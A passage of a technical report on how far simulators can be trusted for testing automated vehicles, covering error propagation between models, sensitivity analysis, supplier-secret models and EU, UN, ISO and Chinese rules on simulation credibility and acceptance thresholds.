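| Share of real failures missed | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
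| Failed if either simulator reports a failure | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Failed only if both report a failure | 36% | 28% | 20% |

The first rule reduces false confidence but produces more false alarms. The second rule produces fewer false alarms but misses more real failures than one simulator would, unless the simulators' errors are identical. MultiSim favours failures on which the simulators agree, which suits a team looking for faults worth investigating. A team deciding whether to skip a track test should use the first rule, or track-test any scenario on which the simulators disagree.

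Whether a second simulator is worth its cost depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first one's. A team can estimate this correlation only with physical tests in which the car failed, by counting how many of those failures each simulator missed and how many both missed. If few such tests exist, the case for a second simulator depends on how differently the two were built. Consistent disagreement between them is then more informative than agreement, because it proves that at least one simulator is wrong about that scenario.

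### Neural and reconstructed simulation

Developers can reconstruct a virtual street from recordings of a real drive instead of building it by hand. In neural rendering, a learned model of the recorded scene produces the images a camera would capture from new positions. Other learned methods make ordinary simulator images look more like photographs. Of the mapping's 179 studies that tried to reduce the reality gap, 6 used neural rendering, 14 used diffusion models to generate or refine content, and 12 used generative adversarial networks, an older technique for creating or translating images.

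If perception errors matter as much for full-size cars as they did in Lambertenghi's experiment, more realistic images should make verdicts more reliable. But when those images are built from a recording, they draw on only what the sensors captured along the path the car took. If the software under test brakes earlier or swerves, the simulator has to fill in views that no camera captured and predict how other drivers would have reacted. The simulation may be least reliable in runs that end in a failure, which matter most, because those may well stray furthest from the recording.

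In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues found high correlations with reconstructed scenes, but these were for the distance to the nearest vehicle rather than for rare failures. They therefore don't show whether simulated verdicts about rare failures hold in physical tests.

A better test would keep the evaluation data separate from the data used to build the simulator, as Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend. To test new viewpoints, for example, a team could drive the same street twice, once in the middle of the lane and once a metre to the left, reconstruct the scene from the first drive only, and check whether the software responds to the simulated second drive as it did to the real one. To test whether simulated road users react realistically, the team would need a track with a second vehicle that responds to the car under test, and would have to stage situations in which that car sometimes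 fails.

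## Why accurate components may not make an accurate vehicle simulation

Physical tests of a whole vehicle are scarce, so a team may prefer to check its models one at a time, the radar model against a radar and the brake model against real brakes. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if every model passes, errors that are acceptable in each one can add up to an unacceptable error in the assembled simulation.

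The connections between models can also be faulty. Schütt and colleagues know of no established standards for checking them, and warn that errors can occur even when the connections seem good. A fault in one part of the simulation can cause a larger error in another. In the simulated run where their test car drove in a circle, a second vehicle reacting to it deviated even more, by more than 9,000 m in total.

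### Following one error around the loop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead, and the simulated radar overstates every distance by 10%. The perception software then reports the obstacle at 44 m. The planner calculates that braking at 4.5 m/s² will stop the car in time, and the brakes deliver exactly that, but stopping in time requires 5 m/s².

If the planner never updates its plan, the car hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. If it recalculates with every new measurement, the radar's error shrinks from 4 m at the start to 0.4 m when the obstacle is 4 m away. The car gradually brakes harder, reaching about 7 m/s² in the last half-metre, and stops in almost the right place. Comparing decelerations would reveal the faulty radar, but comparing stopping positions barely would.

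Feedback doesn't correct every error. If the radar overstated every distance by 4 m, the planner would keep targeting a point 4 m too far away, and the car would hit the obstacle at 22 km/h however often the planner recalculated.

Small errors can also add up. A car travelling at 20 m/s and pointing 1° away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways by 35 cm per second, so unless corrected it is 1.5 m off after a little over four seconds. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) reports that, in neural networks that steer from camera images, steering errors of less than 1° per image could add up to a departure of more than 1.5 m from the middle of the lane. Testing the networks on fixed images and letting them drive a simulated car gave conflicting results in 45.5% to 63.3% of scenarios.

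*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners at several companies consider perception particularly difficult to test, because many environmental factors influence it and its errors can carry over into planning and control.

### Delays between models

A delay can make feedback harmful even if every model is accurate. Suppose a car is 0.2 m left of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it sideways by the measured offset. With current measurements, the car returns to the centre in one step. If the measurements are one step old, the controller keeps correcting an offset that no longer exists, and the car swings repeatedly between 0.2 m right and 0.2 m left of the centre. A simulator that left out the delay would show the car returning to the centre and staying there.

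Delays often arise between models, where component tests can't detect them. Suppose a camera produces an image every 50 milliseconds, the planner runs every 100 and the brakes accept commands every 20. If a pedestrian appears just after the camera produces an image, the car's response may be delayed at all three stages, by up to 170 milliseconds in total, not counting computing time. At 20 m/s, the car travels 3.4 m in that time. If the simulator runs all three in step, this delay disappears and the simulated car reacts earlier than the real one.

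The delays can also vary from run to run. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 simulations of a driverless race car driving the same lap with identical settings. The car's path varied even without simulated sensor noise, partly because the software modules run in parallel and don't always take the same time to compute.

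### Inputs that nobody tested

Engineers choose the inputs when they test a component, but in an assembled simulation the inputs come from other models and may lie outside the component's validity domain. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) mentions a simulator in which a car could brake from 10 m/s to a standstill in less than 3.5 m. That requires a deceleration of more than 14 m/s², nearly twice what tyres with a grip coefficient of 0.8 can deliver. A radar model in such a simulator would receive movements that no real car makes, so its validation on real drives would be little evidence that its output was accurate. The simulated car would also stop in time in situations where a real one would crash.

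Perception software that passed its tests on real radar data may perform better in simulation than on the road if the radar model produces unusually clean data. Testing the software and the radar model separately would not reveal this mismatch.

### When two errors cancel out

Suppose a real car detects a stationary obstacle at 80 m, its brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, and it then slows at 6 m/s². The simulation has the right deceleration but leaves out the delay. At 20 m/s, the simulated car therefore stops 4 m too early, which makes the simulation 4 m too optimistic. An engineer notices the mismatch and shortens the simulated detection range to 76 m, after which the results agree exactly. The agreement holds only at that speed:

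| Speed | Real car | Simulated car | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | stops 69.7 m short | stops 67.7 m short | 2 m too pessimistic |
| 20 m/s | stops 42.7 m short | stops 42.7 m short | none |
| 30 m/s | hits the obstacle at about 12 km/h | stops 1 m short | 2 m too optimistic |

The missing 0.2-second delay leaves out 4 m of travel at 20 m/s and 6 m at 30 m/s. The shortened range offsets 4 m at either speed, so the two errors cancel at 20 m/s but leave an error of 2 m at 30 m/s, enough to turn a crash into a pass. The whole-vehicle match at 20 m/s therefore validated neither the sensor model nor the brake model, and ten more runs at that speed would not have revealed the errors.

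The engineer's mistake was adjusting the sensor to correct the stopping position. Fei and colleagues instead matched their simulated sensors' range to the real detection distance. Doing the same here would have kept the range at 80 m, and the error caused by the missing delay would have remained visible.

The race-car study shows how an error can stay hidden in real data. Sagmeister and colleagues compared their simulations with a lap that a car from the Technical University of Munich drove at Monza in June 2023, reaching 267 km/h. They used the car's own control software and replayed the path it had planned. Starting from a detailed vehicle model, they changed one part at a time, for example by simplifying the tyres, leaving out the delay in the steering, throttle and brakes, or reducing the tyres' grip by 10%. They ran each version 30 times and measured how far the car strayed from its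 planned path.

With or without delays, the detailed model's largest deviation was on average within about 0.1 m of the real car's. With simplified tyres, the error was 0.3 to 0.4 m. But when the speed of the lap was scaled up and down, leaving out the delays changed the car's path even in gentle driving, where the effects of several other simplifications faded.

In gentle driving, the 10% error in grip made less difference than any other change, but near the car's limits its effect was more than 18 times that of any simplification. A team that validated its tyre model only in normal traffic could easily miss an error that determines whether the simulated car can swerve around a child.

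Sagmeister and colleagues had no real data for the scaled laps, so they compared those simulations with their own detailed model. They also lacked data on the tyres and the exact suspension geometry, so they chose values that made the whole simulated car behave like the recorded one. This is sensible, but a tyre parameter fitted this way can absorb an error in another part of the model. Consistent with this, when they left out the way weight shifts between the wheels in bends and under braking, the deviations along the lap matched the real ones about 9% better on average than with the complete model. With only one real lap, this could also be chance.

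Their controller was designed to tolerate disturbances, so feedback probably hid part of each modelling error. They expect a less sophisticated controller to show larger differences between the models.

### Validating the parts or the whole

Many engineers validate individual components before the whole simulation. *Agile Calibration Process of Full-Stack Simulation Frameworks for V2X Communications* (2017), a paper on simulated radio links between vehicles, recommends splitting the problem into smaller pieces and solving each separately to limit complexity. When a component test fails, engineers know where to look. But component tests miss interactions, such as the 170 milliseconds of waiting between the camera, planner and brakes.

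A test of the whole vehicle includes the interactions between components, but a match doesn't explain why the results agree or when they will stop agreeing. In the obstacle example, the team would have needed to test at a second speed to discover the problem, and even then they could not have told from the 2 m error which model to fix.

A team could, in principle, calculate how component errors affect the whole system without testing the whole system. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this, developed at Bosch. The method starts with the difference between the inputs used in simulation and those expected in real use. It then uses test data for the first component to calculate the largest difference in that component's output that is consistent with the input difference. This becomes the input difference for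 the next component, and so on to the end of the chain. The last step is to calculate the highest real failure rate consistent with the last component's output difference.

Tests of the Bosch method used eight mathematical problems, each with a true failure rate of 1%. For the five problems with several components, the method's average upper limits on the failure rate ranged from about 8% to 90%, depending on the problem and how accurate the models and inputs were. These limits are too loose to justify releasing a car, partly because the method assumes the worst at every step. Two simpler methods gave much lower limits, but when the simulated inputs differed from the real ones, 67.5% to 75% of those limits were below the true failure rate. None of the Bosch method's limits were below it in those runs.

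Reeb and colleagues suggest using the method as a safeguard before expensive physical tests, or when only one component of an existing system changes. They leave feedback loops to future work, so the method can't yet track how an error in the brakes feeds back to the sensor.

A more practical approach is to run whole-vehicle tests and also record the signals between components. In the obstacle example, logs from one run at 20 m/s would have exposed both errors: detection at 76 m instead of 80 m, and no delay between the brake command and the deceleration. This approach requires extra instruments on the real car and access to internal signals that a supplier may not provide.

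### Which models deserve more detail?

Few teams can afford to improve every model. Sensitivity analysis shows how strongly each uncertain input affects a result, which helps a team decide where to spend its effort. In the example, the distance left when the car stops is

g = R − vt − v²/(2a)

where *R* is the detection range, *v* the speed, *t* the brake delay and *a* the deceleration. In the simplest version, called local sensitivity analysis, the team calculates how fast *g* changes as each input changes slightly:

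∂g/∂R = 1,  ∂g/∂t = −v,  ∂g/∂a = v²/(2a²)

Multiplying these by the uncertainty in each input shows which one matters most. Take a true range of 80 m, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s²:

| Uncertain input | Effect at 10 m/s | Effect at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range, ±2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Brake delay, ±0.05 s | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Deceleration, ±0.5 m/s² | 0.7 m | 6.3 m |

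At 30 m/s, the team should measure braking first. At 10 m/s, detection range has the largest effect, but the car stops almost 70 m short, so no input on the list could change the verdict.

A simulator has no such formula, so the team changes one input at a time and reruns the simulation. With *p* inputs, this takes only *p* + 1 runs, but the results are accurate only for small changes. If the real deceleration is 5.5 m/s² instead of 6, the car needs 6.8 m more to stop, but this method gives 6.3 m. It can also miss sudden changes, such as the point where a radar stops detecting a pedestrian.

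Global methods cover the whole range of each input. The Morris method repeats the one-at-a-time changes from *r* random starting points, which takes *r*(*p* + 1) runs. An input whose effect varies a lot between starting points either has a non-linear effect or interacts with other inputs. Sobol indices are more exact. The first-order index of an input is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

This index is the share of the variance in the result *Y* that would disappear, on average, if the team knew input *Xᵢ* exactly. A second index also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. With six inputs and 1,000 samples, the usual scheme takes about 8,000 runs, which would take about four weeks at the speed of the detailed simulator that Sorokin and colleagues used for lane changes. Teams can reduce the time by training a fast approximation of the simulator and analysing that instead, but the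 approximation's accuracy then limits the accuracy of the results.

Ngo, Bauer and Resch applied a less computationally demanding relative of the Sobol method to a radar model in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020). A real, stationary radar recorded a car driving a figure of eight in front of it. They simulated the same drive with 390 combinations of six inputs, including antenna gain, noise and the strength of the car's reflections. They then used software to group the radar points in each dataset into clusters, and measured the distance between the real and simulated cluster centres. This ranks the inputs by their effect on the output of software that uses the radar data, rather than on the raw signal.

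Ngo and colleagues found that no single input was mainly responsible for the differences. They could not safely ignore any of the six, because each interacted strongly with others. Such an interaction could arise, for example, because extra noise can hide a weak reflection but not a strong one. The ranking of the inputs also depends on how much each is allowed to vary. Ngo and colleagues suspect they let the signal loss vary too much, which would exaggerate its importance.

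Sensitivity analysis can vary only what a model already contains, so it cannot show that glare matters if the camera model has no glare. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements on Simulation Systems and Models Posed by a Criticality Analysis*, therefore start from known hazards and work out which properties a sensor model needs to reproduce their effects. For glare, a simple camera model should miss or misplace objects close to a bright light. They consider simulating the overexposed pixels impractical because the effect depends heavily on the camera. For reflections, an object near a shiny surface should appear twice.

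### From influential inputs to influential models

A team usually has to choose which model to improve, and a ranking of inputs isn't enough to make that choice. A tyre model might have 40 inputs that each matter slightly, while a brake model has one that matters a lot. Barbedienne and colleagues, from the French research institute IRT SystemX and companies including Renault and Stellantis, looked for a way to assess whole models. They reviewed the literature and compared seven families of methods by rigour, cost, scope and maturity, but ran no experiments.

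None of the methods reviewed was found sufficient. Frameworks for judging a model's credibility, such as NASA's, cover individual models and rely largely on what the models' developers report. Methods that look for correlations between recorded signals need only one simulation run, but they detect only linear relationships.

Barbedienne and colleagues found an idea from neural network research most promising, in which researchers remove part of a network to see how much the result changes. They suggest replacing the brake model in a vehicle simulation with a simplified or degraded version, because removing it would leave other models without the inputs they need. In the obstacle example, using brakes without a delay changes the stopping position by 2 m at 10 m/s and by 6 m at 30 m/s.

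They present this as a possibility and haven't tested it, but Sagmeister and colleagues did much the same with the parts of their race car. If replacing a model changes the results a lot, that model matters, but it isn't necessarily wrong. Replacing one model at a time can also miss two models that matter only in combination.

### Models that suppliers keep secret

All these methods work less well when a team can't see inside its models. Suppliers often deliver a model as a compiled file that the team can run but not read. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard for packaging and connecting models, makes this convenient. With such a file, the team can vary only the inputs the supplier exposes, and may not know the conditions under which the model is valid.

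The experts in the study by Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad thought this was unlikely to change. Sensor suppliers don't want to reveal their products' limitations, and one respondent said that detailed models could give away how a company's driving software works. Another said that resolving differences between companies' rules on intellectual property can take months or years.

A team can still test a supplier's sensor model when its inner workings are secret. If the team drove the simulated car towards an obstacle, it would find that the model detects the obstacle at 76 m, and a track test would show that the real sensor detects it at 80 m. But the team can't repeat this for every object and every kind of weather, so the supplier's list of known weaknesses would be the best guide to what to test.

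The experts proposed several compromises, such as having companies share simplified models or normalize their results to hide the absolute values. A normalized error might show that a sensor model meets an agreed limit, but the customer couldn't convert it into metres of stopping distance. The experts also proposed that suppliers state clearly where their models differ from the real sensor, since labels such as "low", "mid" and "high" fidelity aren't enough. This seems more useful, because a statement that the model detects cars 4 m too late in dry weather would have exposed the faulty range without revealing how the sensor works.

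Dividing a sensor model into parts could also reduce how much of it has to stay secret. *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* (2025) describes a lidar simulation with separate modules for the surroundings, the path of the light and the sensor's signal processing. The modules exchange data in a standard format, so a supplier could in principle hide only the signal processing. The developers add one sensor effect at a time and validate the simulation after each one. Their method doesn't include the customer's own validation, and they note that a sensor simulation that matches real data isn't necessarily suitable for safety tests.

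A team can avoid needing the supplier's confidential details by modelling the errors in what the perception software reports. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) explores these perception error models, which developers can calibrate to real conditions without simulating light or sensor physics. The team still needs recordings from the conditions it wants to test, and its model has to capture how long errors last. Suppose the software processes 20 images per second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If the model draws each miss independently, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second is 0.1²⁰, so this will practically never happen in simulation. But in the track tests of Apollo, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision.

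## What regulations and standards require

A manufacturer can decide for itself how far to trust a simulator during development, but to sell the vehicle it must convince an outside authority that its decision is sound, or at least be able to defend it to one. European rules specify in detail what the manufacturer must document about its simulations, but they set no numerical limit on how far simulated and physical results may differ.

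### What the EU regulation fixes

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles that work in a set area or on a set route, and cars that park themselves. A manufacturer may use simulation to support its application, but the authority can't base an approval on simulation alone and must also run or witness tests of the real vehicle. Many of these tests specify numerical values. For example, a pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy at 15 km/h, and the vehicle must not start emergency braking at more than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a small branch.

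The regulation's part on simulation contains no such figures. It lists five properties that make a simulation credible: what it can do, how accurate it is, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The manufacturer must provide evidence on these in a "simulation handbook" and keep the handbook up to date for as long as it uses the toolchain.

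| Subject | What the manufacturer must document | What the regulation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the purpose of the tests, how the results support the case for the vehicle, and the validation scenarios with the limits of their parameters | which tests to simulate |
| Assumptions | the reasons for each modelling assumption, the limitations that follow, and the fidelity the models need | how much fidelity is enough |
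| Data | the origin and quality of the validation data, and how engineers calibrated the models | how much data to collect |
| Verification | checks for coding faults, estimates of numerical errors, and the parameters that affect the results most | which methods to use |
| Validation | the metrics, the KPIs and evidence that the simulation meets them | which metrics and what limits |
| Uncertainty | how uncertain the inputs, parameters and model structure are, and how much this affects the results | the size of the safety margin |
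| People and versions | the training of the teams that validate and use the toolchain, and which version produced each result | what counts as enough expertise |

The manufacturer must propose a limit on how much the simulation may differ from reality and justify it as acceptable for the purpose of the test. The regulation states only that this threshold is "defined during the M&S [modelling and simulation] analysis".

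The regulation requires the manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in each important input, trace it through the whole toolchain to the result, and add a safety margin that depends on the outcome. But it doesn't specify how confident the manufacturer must be that the margin is large enough. In the earlier pedestrian example, which follows the same reasoning, a manufacturer that tolerates a 10% chance of a wrong pass needs a simulated gap of 0.9 m, and one that tolerates 0.1% needs 1.4 m, though both have added a margin as the regulation requires.

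Other provisions also allow considerable discretion. The manufacturer may validate separate models, the vehicle with its surroundings, the sensors with their surroundings, the complete simulation, or any combination of these. Read literally, this lets the manufacturer validate each model separately without ever comparing the complete simulation with a real car, even though acceptable errors in individual models can add up. The authority may carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain but doesn't have to. It must not substitute its own judgement of the staff's expertise for the manufacturer's.

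The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validation scope. This requirement seems too strong, because no set of track tests can guarantee that. As the braking example with dry and wet roads showed, two models can agree perfectly in every tested condition and differ by several metres in an untested one.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules. Until then, a small-series scheme limited manufacturers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type per year in the EU. The amendment makes it possible to register unlimited numbers of self-parking vehicles and adds technical requirements for them, including a top speed of 30 km/h while parking automatically. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests. The amendment doesn't change the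 rules on simulation credibility, so a framework written when production runs were small now also applies to mass-produced cars.

### Credibility levels without limits

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation contains no thresholds because there are so many possible kinds of virtual test that it is "practically impossible" to provide meaningful KPIs and limits for all of them. The guide also argues that validation alone can't make a simulation fully trustworthy, because real data are hard to get and cover only some conditions. The regulation therefore has authorities assess the whole process behind a simulation, with more scrutiny where a wrong result could do more harm.

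The guide is voluntary. Much of it consists of scoring tables, many adapted from NASA, that run from level 0 for little or no evidence to level 4. For validation, a simulation reaches level 2 if most of its key outputs agree with the reference, level 3 if all key outputs do, and level 4 if all outputs do. The reference can be a sufficiently similar system at level 2, but at level 4 it must be the real system across its full range of operation. The table doesn't define "agree", so a team that allows an error of 0.2 m and one that allows 1 m can both claim level 3.

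In another table, a toolchain's score depends on how much it has changed since its last release. A nearly identical version gets a 4, and one with a new model or major changes gets a 1. This is reasonable because old evidence may not apply to a new model. Still, a team that replaces a faulty radar model with an accurate one would lose points here and need new validation results to regain them.

Ciuffo and colleagues also list ways of comparing simulated with real signals, and some are more useful than others. The maximum error is a good complement to the root-mean-square error because it can't hide a single large deviation. The Sprague-Geers metric separates errors in size from errors in shape:

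size error = √( Σ gᵢ² / Σ mᵢ² ) − 1

shape error = (1/π) arccos [ Σ gᵢmᵢ / √( Σ gᵢ² · Σ mᵢ² ) ]

If the simulated car always brakes half as hard as the real car does on the track, the shape error is zero and the size error is −50%. Pearson's correlation coefficient is still 1.

The guide nevertheless also recommends that coefficient and describes values close to 1 as a sign of good agreement. It prints the formula with an absolute value in the numerator, so a simulated gap that grows steadily while the real one shrinks steadily also scores 1.

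The guide's advice on statistical tests has a less obvious flaw. The null hypothesis is that the model is accurate, so the model passes unless the data are strong enough to reject it. Suppose the real car's smallest gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the simulator gives a single value. With three track runs, the usual *t*-test at the 5% level rejects the simulator only if its value is more than about 1 m from the track average. With 30 runs, it rejects any simulator that is more than 0.15 m off. A simulator that is 0.9 m off can therefore pass after three runs, even though 30 runs would reject one that is only 0.2 m off.

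A team can avoid this by reversing the burden of proof. It first decides how much error is tolerable, then accepts the simulator only if the whole confidence interval for the error lies within that limit. More testing then makes it easier for a sufficiently accurate simulator to pass. But the guide doesn't supply the numerical limit this method needs.

### The UN rules of 2026

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

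Regulation 185 is not in force yet. According to a United Nations notice (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

Like the EU, the UN treats simulation, track tests and road tests as complementary. Besides meeting the credibility criteria for virtual tests, the manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety over the life of the ADS, UN News reported. It must also present a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. An amendment proposed shortly before the June vote required manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to *ADS*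 (2026), a summary on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN drafters chose this approach deliberately. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria.

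Authorities need to know what good evidence looks like to judge a safety case, but the official guidance isn't finished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a draft that covers simulation credibility. The forum won't consider adopting it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the regulation may take effect about two months before the guidance.

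In October 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 contains requirements without instructions for assessing them, as well as instructions for assessing things it doesn't require (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A European Commission paper listed on the same page sets out further work on credibility and testing.

The UN is separately discussing whether to let manufacturers replace physical tests with virtual ones under other vehicle regulations. Most participants at a workshop in May 2026 wanted to build on the new ADS rules, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels. GlobalAutoRegs records that these issues were still open after a later workshop, along with the question of what qualifications authorities and their technical services should have. Those qualifications matter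 a great deal if authorities are to judge each manufacturer's limits case by case.

The United States has taken part in the UN work but is preparing voluntary guidance at home. Its road safety agency is collecting comments until July 2027, and the guidance may include chapters on safety cases and advanced verification and validation methods.

### ISO and Chinese standards

Standards can fill in what regulations leave open. The most relevant new one is ISO/PAS 34506, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in October 2026. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full international standard, and has to review it after a few years.

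ISO/PAS 34506 covers qualifying a simulation's performance, development process, and use. A simulation can fail on any one of these alone. For example, a simulator may match track results but have no record of its development, or it may be accurate and well documented, but people use it to simulate wet roads when its developers validated it only for dry ones.

The specification doesn't cover individual models, so a supplier needs another way to qualify a radar or tyre model. A company that qualifies only the whole simulation can miss errors that cancel out, as in the earlier example of the shortened detection range. ISO charges for the full text, and the specification's scope doesn't show whether the text contains numerical limits.

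China has its own standard in this field, GB/T 47025-2026. It is a recommended national standard (GB/T), so companies don't have to follow it unless a binding rule refers to it. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said that its national regulation builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. More detailed provisions don't necessarily include numerical limits; the EU's detailed rules on simulation, for example, have none.

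### Would one common threshold be better?

Suppose one manufacturer allows its simulator an error of 0.2 m in the smallest gap to a pedestrian, and another allows 1 m. Both can truthfully report that they met their acceptance criteria, and a buyer or a city council can't tell from those reports that one simulator is much more accurate. With a common threshold, the two reports would mean the same thing.

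A common threshold would also stop manufacturers from choosing limits that suit them. Under the EU rules, a company could find that its simulator is off by 0.8 m and then set a limit of 1 m. It would have to justify that limit, but engineers who already know the simulator's error are good at finding justifications for a limit that allows it. The authority would have to spot the problem, and authorities differ in expertise. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a mistake by the least careful authority can put vehicles on the roads in all the other countries. Checking a result against a fixed number would be quicker and depend less on who does the checking.

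It is hard to set one error limit that works for more than one kind of test. If the limit on the error in a gap is 0.3 m, a self-parking car that has to stay 0.2 m from a pillar, and stays 0.4 m away in simulation, could really be only 0.1 m away. The car would wrongly pass, even though the simulator meets the limit. On a motorway, the same limit would reject a simulator that is off by 2 m, even though a car that needs a gap of 20 m and keeps one of 30 m in simulation would still have enough room.

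A percentage limit doesn't solve this. 5% would allow an error of 1.5 m on the motorway, which is reasonable, but only 2 cm at the pillar. Even the precise positioning system that Elster checked was sometimes off by more than 2 cm, so a team using it couldn't have shown that a simulator met the limit there.

The right accuracy limit also depends on the system being tested and what the simulation is used for. A limit on the accuracy of simulated camera images is irrelevant to a planner that receives only a list of objects, and a limit strict enough for deciding whether to release a car is stricter than necessary for deciding which track tests to run first.

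Engineers could tune their simulators to meet a common threshold, for instance by shortening a sensor's range until the stopping position came out right. But they can do the same with a limit they chose themselves, and they can also change that limit. So tuning, though often raised as an objection, isn't much of an argument against a common threshold. It is a better argument for testing simulators in scenarios that their makers haven't seen. Ciuffo and colleagues advise manufacturers to use different scenarios for calibration and validation. An authority could go further and choose some of the validation scenarios itself, since the EU regulation already lets it test the complete toolchain physically.

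The case against one universal error limit is convincing, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to the manufacturer. Regulators could fix the tolerated chance of a wrong pass for each level of possible harm, then derive the permitted error from the margin in each test. The parking simulator and the motorway simulator would then have different limits in metres, but their makers couldn't choose how cautious to be. Regulators would still have to decide how companies may estimate very small chances, because a company that assumes normally distributed errors can calculate a reassuring 0.1% chance of a wrong pass from a few dozen comparisons.

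Common limits in metres or seconds can also work where the test, the type of vehicle and the use of the result are all fixed, as in Euro NCAP's safety ratings.

### Moving the uncertainty onto the road

Eriksson argued in 2026 that European approval leaves uncertainty unresolved and carries it over into road use. The texts partly support this, since the manufacturer proposes the limits, the authority may not test the toolchain itself, and both the EU and the UN rely on monitoring after launch to catch what the earlier assessment missed.

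Some uncertainty would remain under any rules. The EU regulation's only figure for overall safety is an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, and Ciuffo and colleagues stress that manufacturers may use other measures. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this target, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death. That would take 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, about five and a half years. No authority could demand this before launch, even if there were a common threshold for simulators.

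Monitoring finds less severe problems much sooner. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must report without delay any crash that happens with the ADS engaged and causes an injury needing medical help or sets off an airbag. Suppose the simulations had predicted one such crash per million hours, but the true rate is five. The same 1,500 vehicles would have about seven crashes in their first three months instead of one or two, which is strong evidence that the prediction was wrong. By then, there would have been about five more crashes than anyone had agreed to accept. Eriksson's description fits this case well, because road users would be exposed to those extra crashes before the simulation was corrected.

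Starting with a smaller fleet would reduce the harm but slow the learning. With 150 vehicles, collecting the same evidence would take two and a half years. It would take the same number of crashes to expose the error, but if the company acted on the first warnings, it could stop or repair the vehicles while few were on the road.

Near misses could give earlier warnings. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on this to the UN working group, according to documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The research used driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, a measure of following distance would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. The data came from human drivers, though, and an ADS may crash for other reasons, such as failing to detect a pedestrian.

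The current reporting rules are too coarse for checking a simulator. Each year, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle's safety on the road is consistent with its pre-launch findings, but it reports occurrences as totals per hour or per kilometre. Suppose a car regularly passes pedestrians at 1 m where the simulation predicted 1.6 m, and nobody is hurt. The list of reportable occurrences doesn't include such differences, although the manufacturer could use them to discover that its simulator overstates gaps by 0.6 m before anyone is hit.

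## Agreeing indicators and limits before testing

The EU rules let a manufacturer choose its accuracy limits after measuring its simulator's accuracy. The EVIDENT experts' first proposed remedy is for the team to choose its KPIs, limits, scenarios and number of runs before anyone sees a result.

Agreeing indicators and limits first matters because a poor simulator can look good by chance. Suppose a team measures 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of making a poor simulator look acceptable. If the team reports only the best result, its chance of approving a poor simulator is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it had named one indicator beforehand, the chance would have been 5%. Real indicators overlap, since speed, gap and acceleration all describe the same motion, so the true figure is usually lower than 64%.

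Requiring a simulator to pass all 20 indicators creates the opposite problem, because it often rejects good simulators. If a good simulator has an independent 5% chance of failing each indicator, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. A short list of indicators that matter for the decision makes both errors less likely.

Repeating tests has the same effect as adding indicators. If a poor simulator has a 20% chance of passing a series of runs, and the team repeats the series until it passes, the simulator has a 67% chance of being approved within five attempts.

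Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad report that the EVIDENT partners changed scenarios and adjusted simulations by hand several times because track time was short. Sensor failures also left far fewer test cases with complete results. After each problem like these, somebody has to decide what still counts, and even honest people find it hard to decide that neutrally after seeing the results.

### A specimen for one braking test

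Suppose a team wants to use a simulator to check new software versions between track sessions. In the test, the car brakes from 40 km/h for an adult pedestrian crossing the road. It must stay at least 0.5 m away, and in simulation it usually stays 1.5 m away. The team could write down the following before the first run:

| Item | What the team agrees |
|---|---|
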